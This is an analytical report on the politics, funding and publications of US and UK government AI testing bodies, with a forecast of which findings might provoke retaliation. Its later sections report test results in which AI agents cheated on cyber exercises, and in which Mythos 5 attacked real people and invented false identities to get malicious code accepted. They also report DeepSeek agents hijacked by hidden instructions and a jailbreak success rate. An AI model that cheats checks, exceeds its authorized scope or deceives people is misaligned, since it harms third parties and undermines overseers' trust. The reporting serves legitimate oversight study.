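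But few of them established lasting research groups. Only 35% of the people trained by founders went on to train anyone else, and most of the 24 researchers in the third generation appeared in the last five years or so. Wiebe started with authors he knew and did not compare gun research with other fields, so 35% may be less unusual than it seems. Some trainees had also had little time to become mentors. His results suggest that the field is shorter of senior people to teach than of newcomers.

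That shortage affected who got the new grants. About 64% of the money that The Trace counted went to researchers in seven states, and the University of Michigan, which had kept a gun research program going, received 23%. Kelly Drane of the Giffords Law Center attributed the uneven distribution to the lack of researchers elsewhere. Interest has grown quickly. Crifasi remembered about 60 people at a 2018 conference on guns and young people, and about 700 at the field's main conference five years later.

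Some data are still missing too. Experts had asked for research on how guns reach criminals, but The Trace found that the CDC and NIH had funded no studies of it in five years. That count did not include grants from the Justice Department, which may be better suited to the subject. But the Tiahrt restrictions on gun-trace data remain in force and, unlike the Dickey Amendment, do not need renewing each year. The FBI must also destroy identifying information from approved background checks within 24 hours, so researchers cannot use it to study who buys guns.

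Canada has a permanent gap in its census data. Statistics Canada withheld the 2011 survey results for more than 1,100 small communities because too few people had replied. Comparing the 2006 and 2016 censuses shows how those communities changed over the decade, but not whether a rise in poverty, for example, came before or after 2011.

AHRQ may face a similar problem even if Congress or a court makes it spend its money. A former program officer told KFF Health News that the agency had fired all its grant managers, so it would first have to hire people who could award the grants.

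## 2023 to 2026: What has happened to government AI testing bodies

Congress kept funding the health research agency AHRQ in 2026 while the agency's staff fell by three-quarters. The US government's AI testing center has had different problems. It has kept its budget and may get a larger one, but in April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days, and in June officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Press reports attribute these decisions to a feud with an AI company, rivalry among officials and worries about national security. None of the reports cites a published finding as the reason for either decision.

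The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its closest counterpart is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is several times larger.

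### How testers get access to models

AI testing bodies measure what advanced models can do, particularly whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. The bodies also check how well a company's safeguards prevent such uses.

One common method is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem, developed in partnership with the center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale keeps the test data private because a model that had seen the questions in training could score well without being good at chemistry.

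AI agents, which carry out many steps without further instructions, are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher interviewed for Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but CAISI needs developers to give it access to unreleased ones. American companies do this voluntarily, and CAISI would lose much of its access if they stopped. A car safety regulator doesn't depend on manufacturers in this way, because it can buy a new car and crash it without their help. The AI companies also don't have to act on what CAISI tells them.

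### From safety institute to standards center

President Biden's administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, shortly after he signed an executive order on AI safety. In 2024, NIST launched a consortium of about 200 outside organizations to advise on measuring AI safety.

Republicans opposed the policy from the start. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order because it "imposes radical left-wing ideas" on AI development (quoted in The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, and in June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI. The consortium dropped "safety" from its name a year later.

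A finding is unlikely to have caused any of this. The Republicans made their promise before the institute had published a test of any leading model, and new administrations often replace the people who run their predecessors' programs. A change of priorities is enough to explain the new name.

It is less clear how much the work itself changed in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, regards the renaming as more than cosmetic because it came with a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. But two people familiar with the center told Transformer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that it had gone on testing advanced models as before. It also kept some of its best-known staff and its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The center came through the change of president surprisingly well, given that the governing party had associated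 it with radical ideas.

### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's new director. Four days later the White House asked him to resign. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports only that some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the cause.

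The feud had become serious two months earlier, in February, when the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards against the use of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance. Burns had no time to publish anything as director, and nobody has suggested that he was planning a test that officials wanted to prevent.

It is reasonable to object to appointing someone to test his former employer's products, but Burns could have left decisions about Anthropic's models to someone else. The administration evidently did not object to everyone who had worked for an AI company, since Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, had worked for OpenAI and was still in his job in July. However, Christiano was not the director, and OpenAI was not in a dispute with the Pentagon.

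The evidence that Burns lost his job because of the feud is fairly strong, though some of it comes from unnamed officials. It does not show retaliation for a finding, because the grievance was against Anthropic, not the center. The dismissal could still affect the center's work. Many of the people best qualified to test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, and they now know they could lose the job over a former employer's quarrel with the government.

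### The order to stop publishing

In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had wanted it removed while they finished an executive order on AI. The deletion does not show that the agreements ended. Governments often hold back an announcement while a related policy is unsettled, so this is the weakest case for retaliation among the 2026 events.

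Trump signed the order shortly before the Journal's article appeared in June. According to Stanciuc, the order is a reduced version of earlier plans and asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review. Administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The center could keep testing models for the government.

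The Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control the testing. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo published about the same time mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats. If this account is right, officials had a reason to stop the reports regardless of their findings, because the reports helped establish CAISI as the government's main tester.

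The security argument also has some force. By 2026 some models could carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed account of how a safeguard failed might help an attacker. But CAISI also published comparisons of different models' performance, which are much less useful to attackers. Officials could have withheld the sensitive details and let the center publish the rest. They also seem not to have objected to DualChem, even though it covers a sensitive subject, chemistry that could be misused. Scale published that benchmark in October, with results for about 30 advanced models.

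Officials presented the halt as temporary. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and on November 8, five months after the order, the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research. Carrying out an executive order becomes a less convincing explanation the longer the halt continues. The Pentagon also restricted access to its weapons testers' old reports that summer, likewise on security grounds.

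CAISI's results could have been awkward for the administration in a dispute that June. Citing national security, the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but that its evaluation had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. If CAISI had published its results, outsiders could have judged whether they supported the order. That would give officials a motive for keeping the center quiet, but none of the press accounts connects the halt to this dispute.

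There is only weak evidence that officials stopped the reports to punish CAISI for a finding, and much better evidence that they wanted to decide what the public would learn from its tests. Either way, people outside the government can't see a bad result.

The Journal's sources thought that stopping CAISI's public work had put the center's future in doubt. A month later, Transformer concluded instead that CAISI was "sidelined" but not under threat. Transformer's judgment looks more accurate so far, since the center was still operating in November.

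### A vacancy, a new name and a new reporting line

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns in April, resigned after about three months, and his resignation was confirmed on July 20. SAN counts him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. If Kelly was the first, the three departures spanned closer to a year and a half.

SAN reports no reason for Fall's departure. According to Transformer, he had been briefed on the capabilities of Anthropic's models and had held technical meetings with the company, but people closer to the president made the decisions. A director in that position might well resign without being forced out, so his departure is poor evidence of retaliation unless more comes out about it.

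In July the Commerce Department said it could name a permanent director for the center within weeks. By November 8 it had not done so, and the head of NIST was also the center's acting director. An acting head with another full-time job has less time to argue for publication or a bigger budget. Still, the center can operate without a permanent director, unlike the Chemical Safety Board, which cannot operate without members.

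The center got its third name because Trump ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", not because of its findings. The order also applied to agencies that do not test AI models, so it was clearly not aimed at the center. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA employees rushing to change that agency's communications and digital systems. NIST's general page about AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified on September 30, 2026, and now uses the new term throughout its description of the agency's work.

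The change in whom the center reports to may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could alter or bury results that embarrass the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, because an office that the president's advisers find useful may receive more money but have less freedom.

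The White House is not publicly known to have changed any of the center's results, but outsiders have no way to notice a change while the center publishes nothing. EPA's requirement that political leaders approve research resembles the center's new reporting line more closely than McEntarfer's dismissal does, because both can affect a result before it is finished. However, EPA's requirement was in a written memo that Congress could question officials about, while the center's arrangement is informal and known only from anonymous sources.

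### Up to $10 million

The fiscal 2026 spending agreement required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the agreement as providing "up to $10,000,000" of that money to expand NIST's AI work through CAISI. The $10 million is a maximum, though news reports often treat it as CAISI's budget. NIST could give CAISI less, spend the difference on other AI research, and still comply.

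The agreement also gave the center some protection. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reported that agencies would need congressional approval to relocate an office or to cut a program's staff or funding by more than 5%. They would also have to give 45 days' notice of layoffs. These rules would make it difficult to dismantle the center quietly, as EPA did with its research office, but they do not prevent the White House from removing a director or stopping a report. They may also explain why the new reporting line is informal, because a formal transfer to the White House would probably need the appropriations committees' approval. There is no direct evidence that officials were trying to avoid this.

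CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. The loan raised its 2026 budget to about $15 million. A third of that budget is borrowed money that will run out after the second year unless Congress or the fund replaces it.

For fiscal 2027, the House and Senate have taken different positions on NIST as a whole. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 32 to 28 on May 13, 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The bill would give NIST about $1 billion, a cut of $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). That is a cut of about 14% from an implied 2026 figure of $1.16 billion. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion that year, so the implied figure must leave some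 of it out, probably money for local projects. The same bill would cut the National Science Foundation by 20% and NASA's science programs by 18%, so NIST does not seem to have been singled out.

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its version of the bill on November 12. It would provide $81.06 billion in total, about 4% more than the $78 billion for 2026. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research at NIST and other science agencies that the committee wants to support. How much of NIST's money reaches the center depends on a separate instruction like the one for 2026. If the center's maximum were cut by the same percentage as NIST's budget in the House bill, it would be about $8.6 million, but either chamber could protect or raise it.

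Another House committee wanted a larger sum. On June 25, the same month officials stopped the center's reports, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to establish CAISI in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported a higher figure. According to Transformer, House rules prevented the committee from exceeding the appropriators' limit of $20 million.

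An authorization allows Congress to provide money but does not provide any, so the center would receive nothing from the bill until appropriators acted.

| Source or proposal | Amount a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 spending agreement | Up to $10 million | Enacted in January 2026 |
| Technology Modernization Fund | About $5 million | A loan for two years |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million authorized | Approved by the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
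| Great American AI Act | $100 million authorized | A draft that had not been introduced by July 2026 |

The center currently depends on the commerce secretary's willingness to keep it. Besides money, a law would give it a legal mandate, which Transformer argues would protect it from a hostile administration and help it recruit. That protection would be limited, since legal mandates did not stop the EPA from closing its research office or the Pentagon from cutting its weapons testers.

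The center also has allies outside Congress. In April, 26 organizations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The signers included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and several AI safety groups. In June, OpenAI called for giving the center more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies.

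OpenAI may sincerely value the tests, but it also had a commercial reason to support CAISI. The new executive order gave security officials a larger role, and they might be more willing than CAISI to delay a release. A company that expects the government to test its models will probably prefer a tester it knows, particularly one that cannot block sales. Perhaps for a similar reason, the chemical industry has supported the Chemical Safety Board, which also cannot punish companies. AI companies' support for CAISI could weaken if the center gained the power to block a release or published a result that lost one of them a large contract.

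### What the November election changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January, Democrats will lead the appropriations committees and subcommittees. In the House, the senior Democrats in 2026 were Rosa DeLauro on the full committee and Grace Meng on the subcommittee that funds NIST. Senior members usually become chairs when their party takes control.

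If the current stopgap is extended to March 31, as the White House has proposed, the new majorities will set the center's budget soon after taking office, when they write the final spending law for fiscal 2027. Until then, the center can generally keep spending at its 2026 rate. Any bill that has not become law by early January will expire with the old Congress, including the one the House Science Committee approved unanimously, which its supporters would then have to reintroduce.

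Democrats still can't pass a spending law alone, because they will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. But funding for the center was never a partisan issue the way gun research was. A Republican Congress provided the $10 million, and every Republican who voted in the House Science Committee supported putting the center into law. A cut was not very likely before the election, and the result makes it less likely.

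It could make more difference to publication. Democratic chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which the members who asked about the missing reports in August could not do without Republican help. They could also try to make some of the center's money conditional on publishing its assessments. The president might refuse to sign a bill with that condition, or officials might delay complying, as the Pentagon did when appropriators asked for a report on its testing office.

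The larger AI bills have become less certain. Obernolte's proposals depended on cooperation with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Lau and colleagues, she was rewriting a separate bill that she and Obernolte had sponsored, and might go ahead without him. A version with only Democratic support would have little chance of becoming law while Trump is president. In November, members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety, which may be a better route for a modest bill about the center.

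### The British institute

The British government also founded its institute in November 2023. In February 2025 it too dropped "safety" from the name, and the body became the AI Security Institute. Its new remit focused on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer covered bias or freedom of speech. As in the United States, the change followed a shift in political priorities, and there is no sign that a test result provoked it. However, the British institute has not lost directors on the scale that the American center has, and its findings still reach the public.

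It also has much more money, although published comparisons differ. The Associated Press puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. Most of the difference comes from how they count the American money. Eight times the $10 million maximum set by Congress is $80 million. Six times the $15 million CAISI had to spend in 2026, including the loan, is $90 million. The two comparisons therefore imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

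Transformer adds that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. It therefore has up to twice as much money per employee, some of which probably pays for computing power and outside research. It can also test more models at once, or spend longer on each.

Some of UK AISI's results appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. In July 2026 Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, but none from CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI was more productive, but the comparison may be unfair because CAISI was by then under orders not to publish its own assessments, and it might have reported problems to the companies privately.

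The British institute also has ties to political leaders and the security services. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It still allows companies to publish vulnerabilities it finds. This weakens the argument that CAISI had to stop publishing because security officials had become more involved. It also suggests that a closer relationship with the White House need not stop CAISI from publishing.

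UK AISI has little more legal protection than CAISI. It is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers. Ministers could replace its leaders or restrict its publications without a vote in Parliament, much as Harper's ministers restricted Canadian scientists. They have probably had less reason to do so, because most of the companies whose models AISI tests are American. A bad result is therefore less likely to embarrass a British minister than a US official who has promoted those companies as proof of national leadership.

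## Which AI test findings would most likely provoke retaliation

No government AI testing body is known to have lost money or staff because of a result it published, so this forecast relies on what happened to other research and investigation bodies. Those cases suggest that the US testing center would most risk retaliation by reporting that AI models favor the president's side in politics. It would risk almost as much by reporting that a system used by the military or another agency failed, or that a company allied with the president has weak safeguards. It would risk much less by reporting that AI is safer than officials have claimed.

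### Conditions that raised the risk

A finding is more likely to provoke retaliation if it harms an organized group with political access. The surgeons who attacked AHCPR in 1995 had a professional society, a lobby group and a personal connection to a congressman's office. The Chemical Safety Board doesn't fit this pattern well, because chemical companies are at least as well organized as those surgeons and have defended the board. A powerful group probably threatens an investigator only when it expects to lose more from the findings than it gains from having the investigator.

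It also matters whether a finding contradicts a leader's own claim or favored project. Erika McEntarfer lost her job because Trump thought her bureau's figures made him look bad. But the 2018 climate assessment contradicted him too, and he said only that he didn't believe it.

A public, easily quoted finding gives opponents something to attack. Kellermann's 1993 study reduced the danger of keeping a gun at home to a single number, and gun-control groups were using it the day it appeared. But officials who expect an embarrassing headline may act before there is a finding. The Pentagon's weapons testers lost most of their posts before they had any result on Golden Dome.

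Small bodies with few defenders are also more vulnerable to retaliation, though a lack of defenders seems to affect whether an attack succeeds more than whether anyone attempts one. In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had little outside support, but kept AHCPR, which insurers and medical societies wanted. GAO is much larger and has strong support in the Senate, yet House Republicans have twice proposed deep cuts to it.

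### Scoring the findings

For each condition, a finding scores zero if the condition is absent, one if it is partly met or depends on circumstances, and two if it clearly applies. The US center is small whatever it reports, so the fourth score reflects only how few people would defend it over that finding. The scores assume that the center publishes while Trump is president.

| Finding | Group harmed | Leader contradicted | Easy to quote | Few defenders | Total | Main reason |
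|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models favor the president's side | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | It embarrasses the president personally, and companies would rather avoid the subject |
| A system used by the military or another agency fails | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | The agency and its supplier both look bad, but much of the detail may be secret |
| A politically allied company's safeguards are weak | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | The company can complain to the president, though competitors might back the testers |
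| A leading domestic model is too dangerous to release | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | The company could lose a lot of revenue, but security officials may agree with the finding |
| A foreign model equals or beats domestic ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | It contradicts claims of American dominance, but politicians worried about China would use it |
| Models favor the president's opponents | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | It supports a complaint the president already makes |
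| Risks are smaller than officials claimed | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | It embarrasses officials who restricted a model, but companies would welcome it |

Giving the conditions equal weight is a guess, and a finding with a low total can still provoke retaliation. The July 2025 jobs report would get only four points, because it harmed no organized group and economists across the political spectrum defended the bureau. Yet it led to the clearest retaliation of the earlier cases. One condition may be enough when a leader is angry and can act alone.

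The score for a dangerous domestic model depends heavily on what the administration wants at the time. Its June 2026 ban on foreign use of Anthropic's most capable models, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic, lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV. Later that month, Stratfor's *U.S.: Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few government-approved organizations. Both actions restricted the companies, not the testers, and a finding that the models were dangerous would have helped officials justify the restrictions. If the president had already praised a model as safe, the same finding would get six points instead of five.

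### What the US center published about Chinese models

In September 2025 the center, then called CAISI, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The testers also tried hijacking AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. The testers also used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals. With it, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

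Officials welcomed the report. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". The report's measurements may well be right, but they don't show whether the government tolerates unwelcome results.

Later results were less flattering. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April with a method borrowed from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes, assuming that

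odds of success = e^(ability − difficulty).

On the published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. But V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks compared. In the 2025 report, an American model had been 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best.

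The gap then narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a Chinese model released on June 16. The model matched an American one from December 2025 in overall ability, about six months behind, and one from February 2026 in cyber ability, about four months behind. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. UK AISI's comparison, summarized on its website, put recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

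In July the two governments' testers jointly examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In a separate test using 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, which the strongest models managed for about 20 of the flaws.

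Both July assessments appeared after officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, so the halt was not complete. (The GLM assessment is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so the center must have finished or revised it later.) The Associated Press said in November that the center had stopped publishing, which may describe the months after July. Officials had perhaps decided that work on Chinese models could continue. The simpler explanation for this is that Trump, in his AI Action Plan of July 2025, had told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The decision would also fit the ranking, because these findings were the least likely to embarrass the administration or an American company.

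There is no sign that anyone punished CAISI for reporting that Chinese models were catching up. Politicians from both parties used the results to defend it. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the North Carolina Republican praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese and American models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why officials had blocked the reports, and cited the Kimi K3 results as a reason the center needed a permanent director. According to NDTV, the administration was meanwhile considering limits on Chinese open models, and evidence of the models' abilities could help justify those limits. Five points may therefore be too many for this finding, although CAISI has not yet reported that a Chinese model was the best overall.

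CAISI's publications are a poor sample of its findings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Under President Biden, the American and British institutes published joint tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the five assessments of individual models that CAISI is known to have published since September 2025 cover only Chinese companies. Any result that could have angered the White House is probably among those CAISI kept private.

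### Findings about political speech

CAISI also used to measure how much Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's claims. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. That December it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% when asked in English.

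The V4 Pro, GLM and Kimi K3 assessments contain no such results. Khanna asked Lutnick whether CAISI would resume these tests, which the AI Action Plan had specifically requested. The omission began before the June order, since the V4 Pro assessment came out on May 1. Lack of time might explain it for Kimi K3, which the testers assessed within a week of its release, but seems less likely for GLM, whose assessment ran to 21 pages. The method would work equally well on American politicians' talking points, which might make some officials uneasy, but nobody has reported that as the reason for the omission.

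The best evidence on how the administration treats research into political speech comes from outside AI testing. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled hundreds of grants, including some for studies of misinformation and disinformation. On April 18 it said it would not support research on combating misinformation if people could use that research to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. Trump had signed an order against government censorship on his first day back in office. House Republicans had been investigating disinformation researchers since 2023, accusing them of helping officials and social media companies suppress conservative views.

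No single finding seems to have provoked the cancellations. The foundation chose grants by subject and also cancelled many on diversity, so this was partly a change of priorities. The concern about censorship deserves some weight because federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts, but funding research on how rumors spread does not remove posts. The episode is good evidence that this administration will end research on political speech because of how it expects people to use the results. It is weaker evidence of how the administration would treat a testing center inside the Commerce Department with allies in both parties.

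A finding that popular models are biased against conservatives would be much safer, because it would support Trump's campaign against what he calls "woke" AI. As part of that campaign, he ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only AI models that met standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. Evidence that a model leans right, or repeats a false claim the president has made, would put the center in roughly the position McEntarfer was in. The center can avoid this danger by never testing American models for political bias, so a chilling effect is more likely than an open dispute.

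### What UK AISI published about American models

UK AISI has published many more results on American companies' models, and some flattered the companies. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. Anthropic claimed that Mythos was too powerful for general release, so a government test showing its power supported that claim.

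Results about the models' behavior were less welcome. In July 2026 the institute reported that five OpenAI and Anthropic models had all cheated in its cyber tests, for example by searching online for the answers or attacking systems outside the exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The institute regarded these rates as minimums because the AI system that checked the runs may have missed some cheating.

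A more serious finding came later that month, when a security alert showed data leaving one of the institute's test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. The agents had internet access, and the institute had switched off the companies' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project, then invented people to persuade the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it.

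Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. But the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The institute accepted some of the blame because it had not told the agents how they could use the internet, had set up some tasks incorrectly, and had no live monitoring. Simon Willison, a software developer, was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' internet access, and thought the attacks were unsurprising under those conditions. His criticism was fair and was not retaliation, but a hostile minister could have used the same facts to argue for cutting the institute's funding.

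The companies responded calmly. Anthropic thanked the institute and confirmed that its model had invented the false identities, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, which cites Reuters. OpenAI pointed out that the agents' instructions had been unclear about internet use. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that on the same day OpenAI disclosed a problem that another testing partner had found. It was easy for both companies to be gracious because customers could not buy the models in the form the institute had tested.

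OpenAI had more at stake with GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. Its safety documentation described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's claims could both be true, since they came from different tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out independent findings of this kind, although the longer safety document included them. Leaving them out of the announcement was selective advertising, which is much milder than anything the gun lobby or the back surgeons did.

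Access to models may be a bigger problem for the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to withhold new models from UK AISI at the White House's request (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The timing, about seven weeks after the incident report, is suspicious, but a general security policy explains the decision at least as well as anger over a finding. The administration had already blocked foreign users, who include the British testers, from Anthropic's best models in June. Whatever the motive, the White House and the companies could limit the institute's work without any control over its budget.

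### Objections to the ranking

The ranking may underestimate how much AI companies want government testers, since OpenAI has supported CAISI much as the chemical industry supported its investigators. A favorable government test can reassure customers and regulators in a way a company's own test can't. But AI companies have alternatives that chemical companies lack. The Associated Press notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit and whose services they can drop. A company annoyed by a government test could give its next model to one of these firms instead.

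Officials may also not need to punish a finding if they can keep it secret. Trump's June 2026 order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. According to Budd's letter, the head of the National Security Agency would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the testing center to the White House. If officials can classify any awkward result, open retaliation will be rare even for the findings at the top of the table, and its absence will not mean that the testers are free from interference.

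The strongest objection is that there are too few earlier cases, only about a dozen, to yield probabilities, and most are in the record because somebody suspected retaliation. The AI publications add little evidence. Suppose the government didn't punish CAISI for any of its five assessments of Chinese models. If the chance of punishment were 45% each time and the cases were independent, the center would still go unpunished all five times about 5% of the time (0.55 to the fifth power). Five unpunished publications therefore can't rule out even a fairly high risk, and they cover only one kind of finding. A total of six in the table should mean only that a finding is probably riskier than one with a total of three.

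### What would show the ranking wrong

The clearest test of this ranking would be a published report showing that a military system, or a model from a company close to the president, performed badly. If the center still had its money, senior staff and freedom to publish a year later, the six points for those findings would look too high. One such case might be luck, but three or four probably would not be. The ranking would also be wrong if officials tolerated these reports but punished the center for a reassuring result, or for reporting that a Chinese model had taken the lead.

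Findings about political bias should be the most likely to provoke retaliation. This prediction would be wrong if the center resumed its tests of political content, extended them to American models and published the results without retaliation. Publishing only findings of left-wing bias would not test the prediction.

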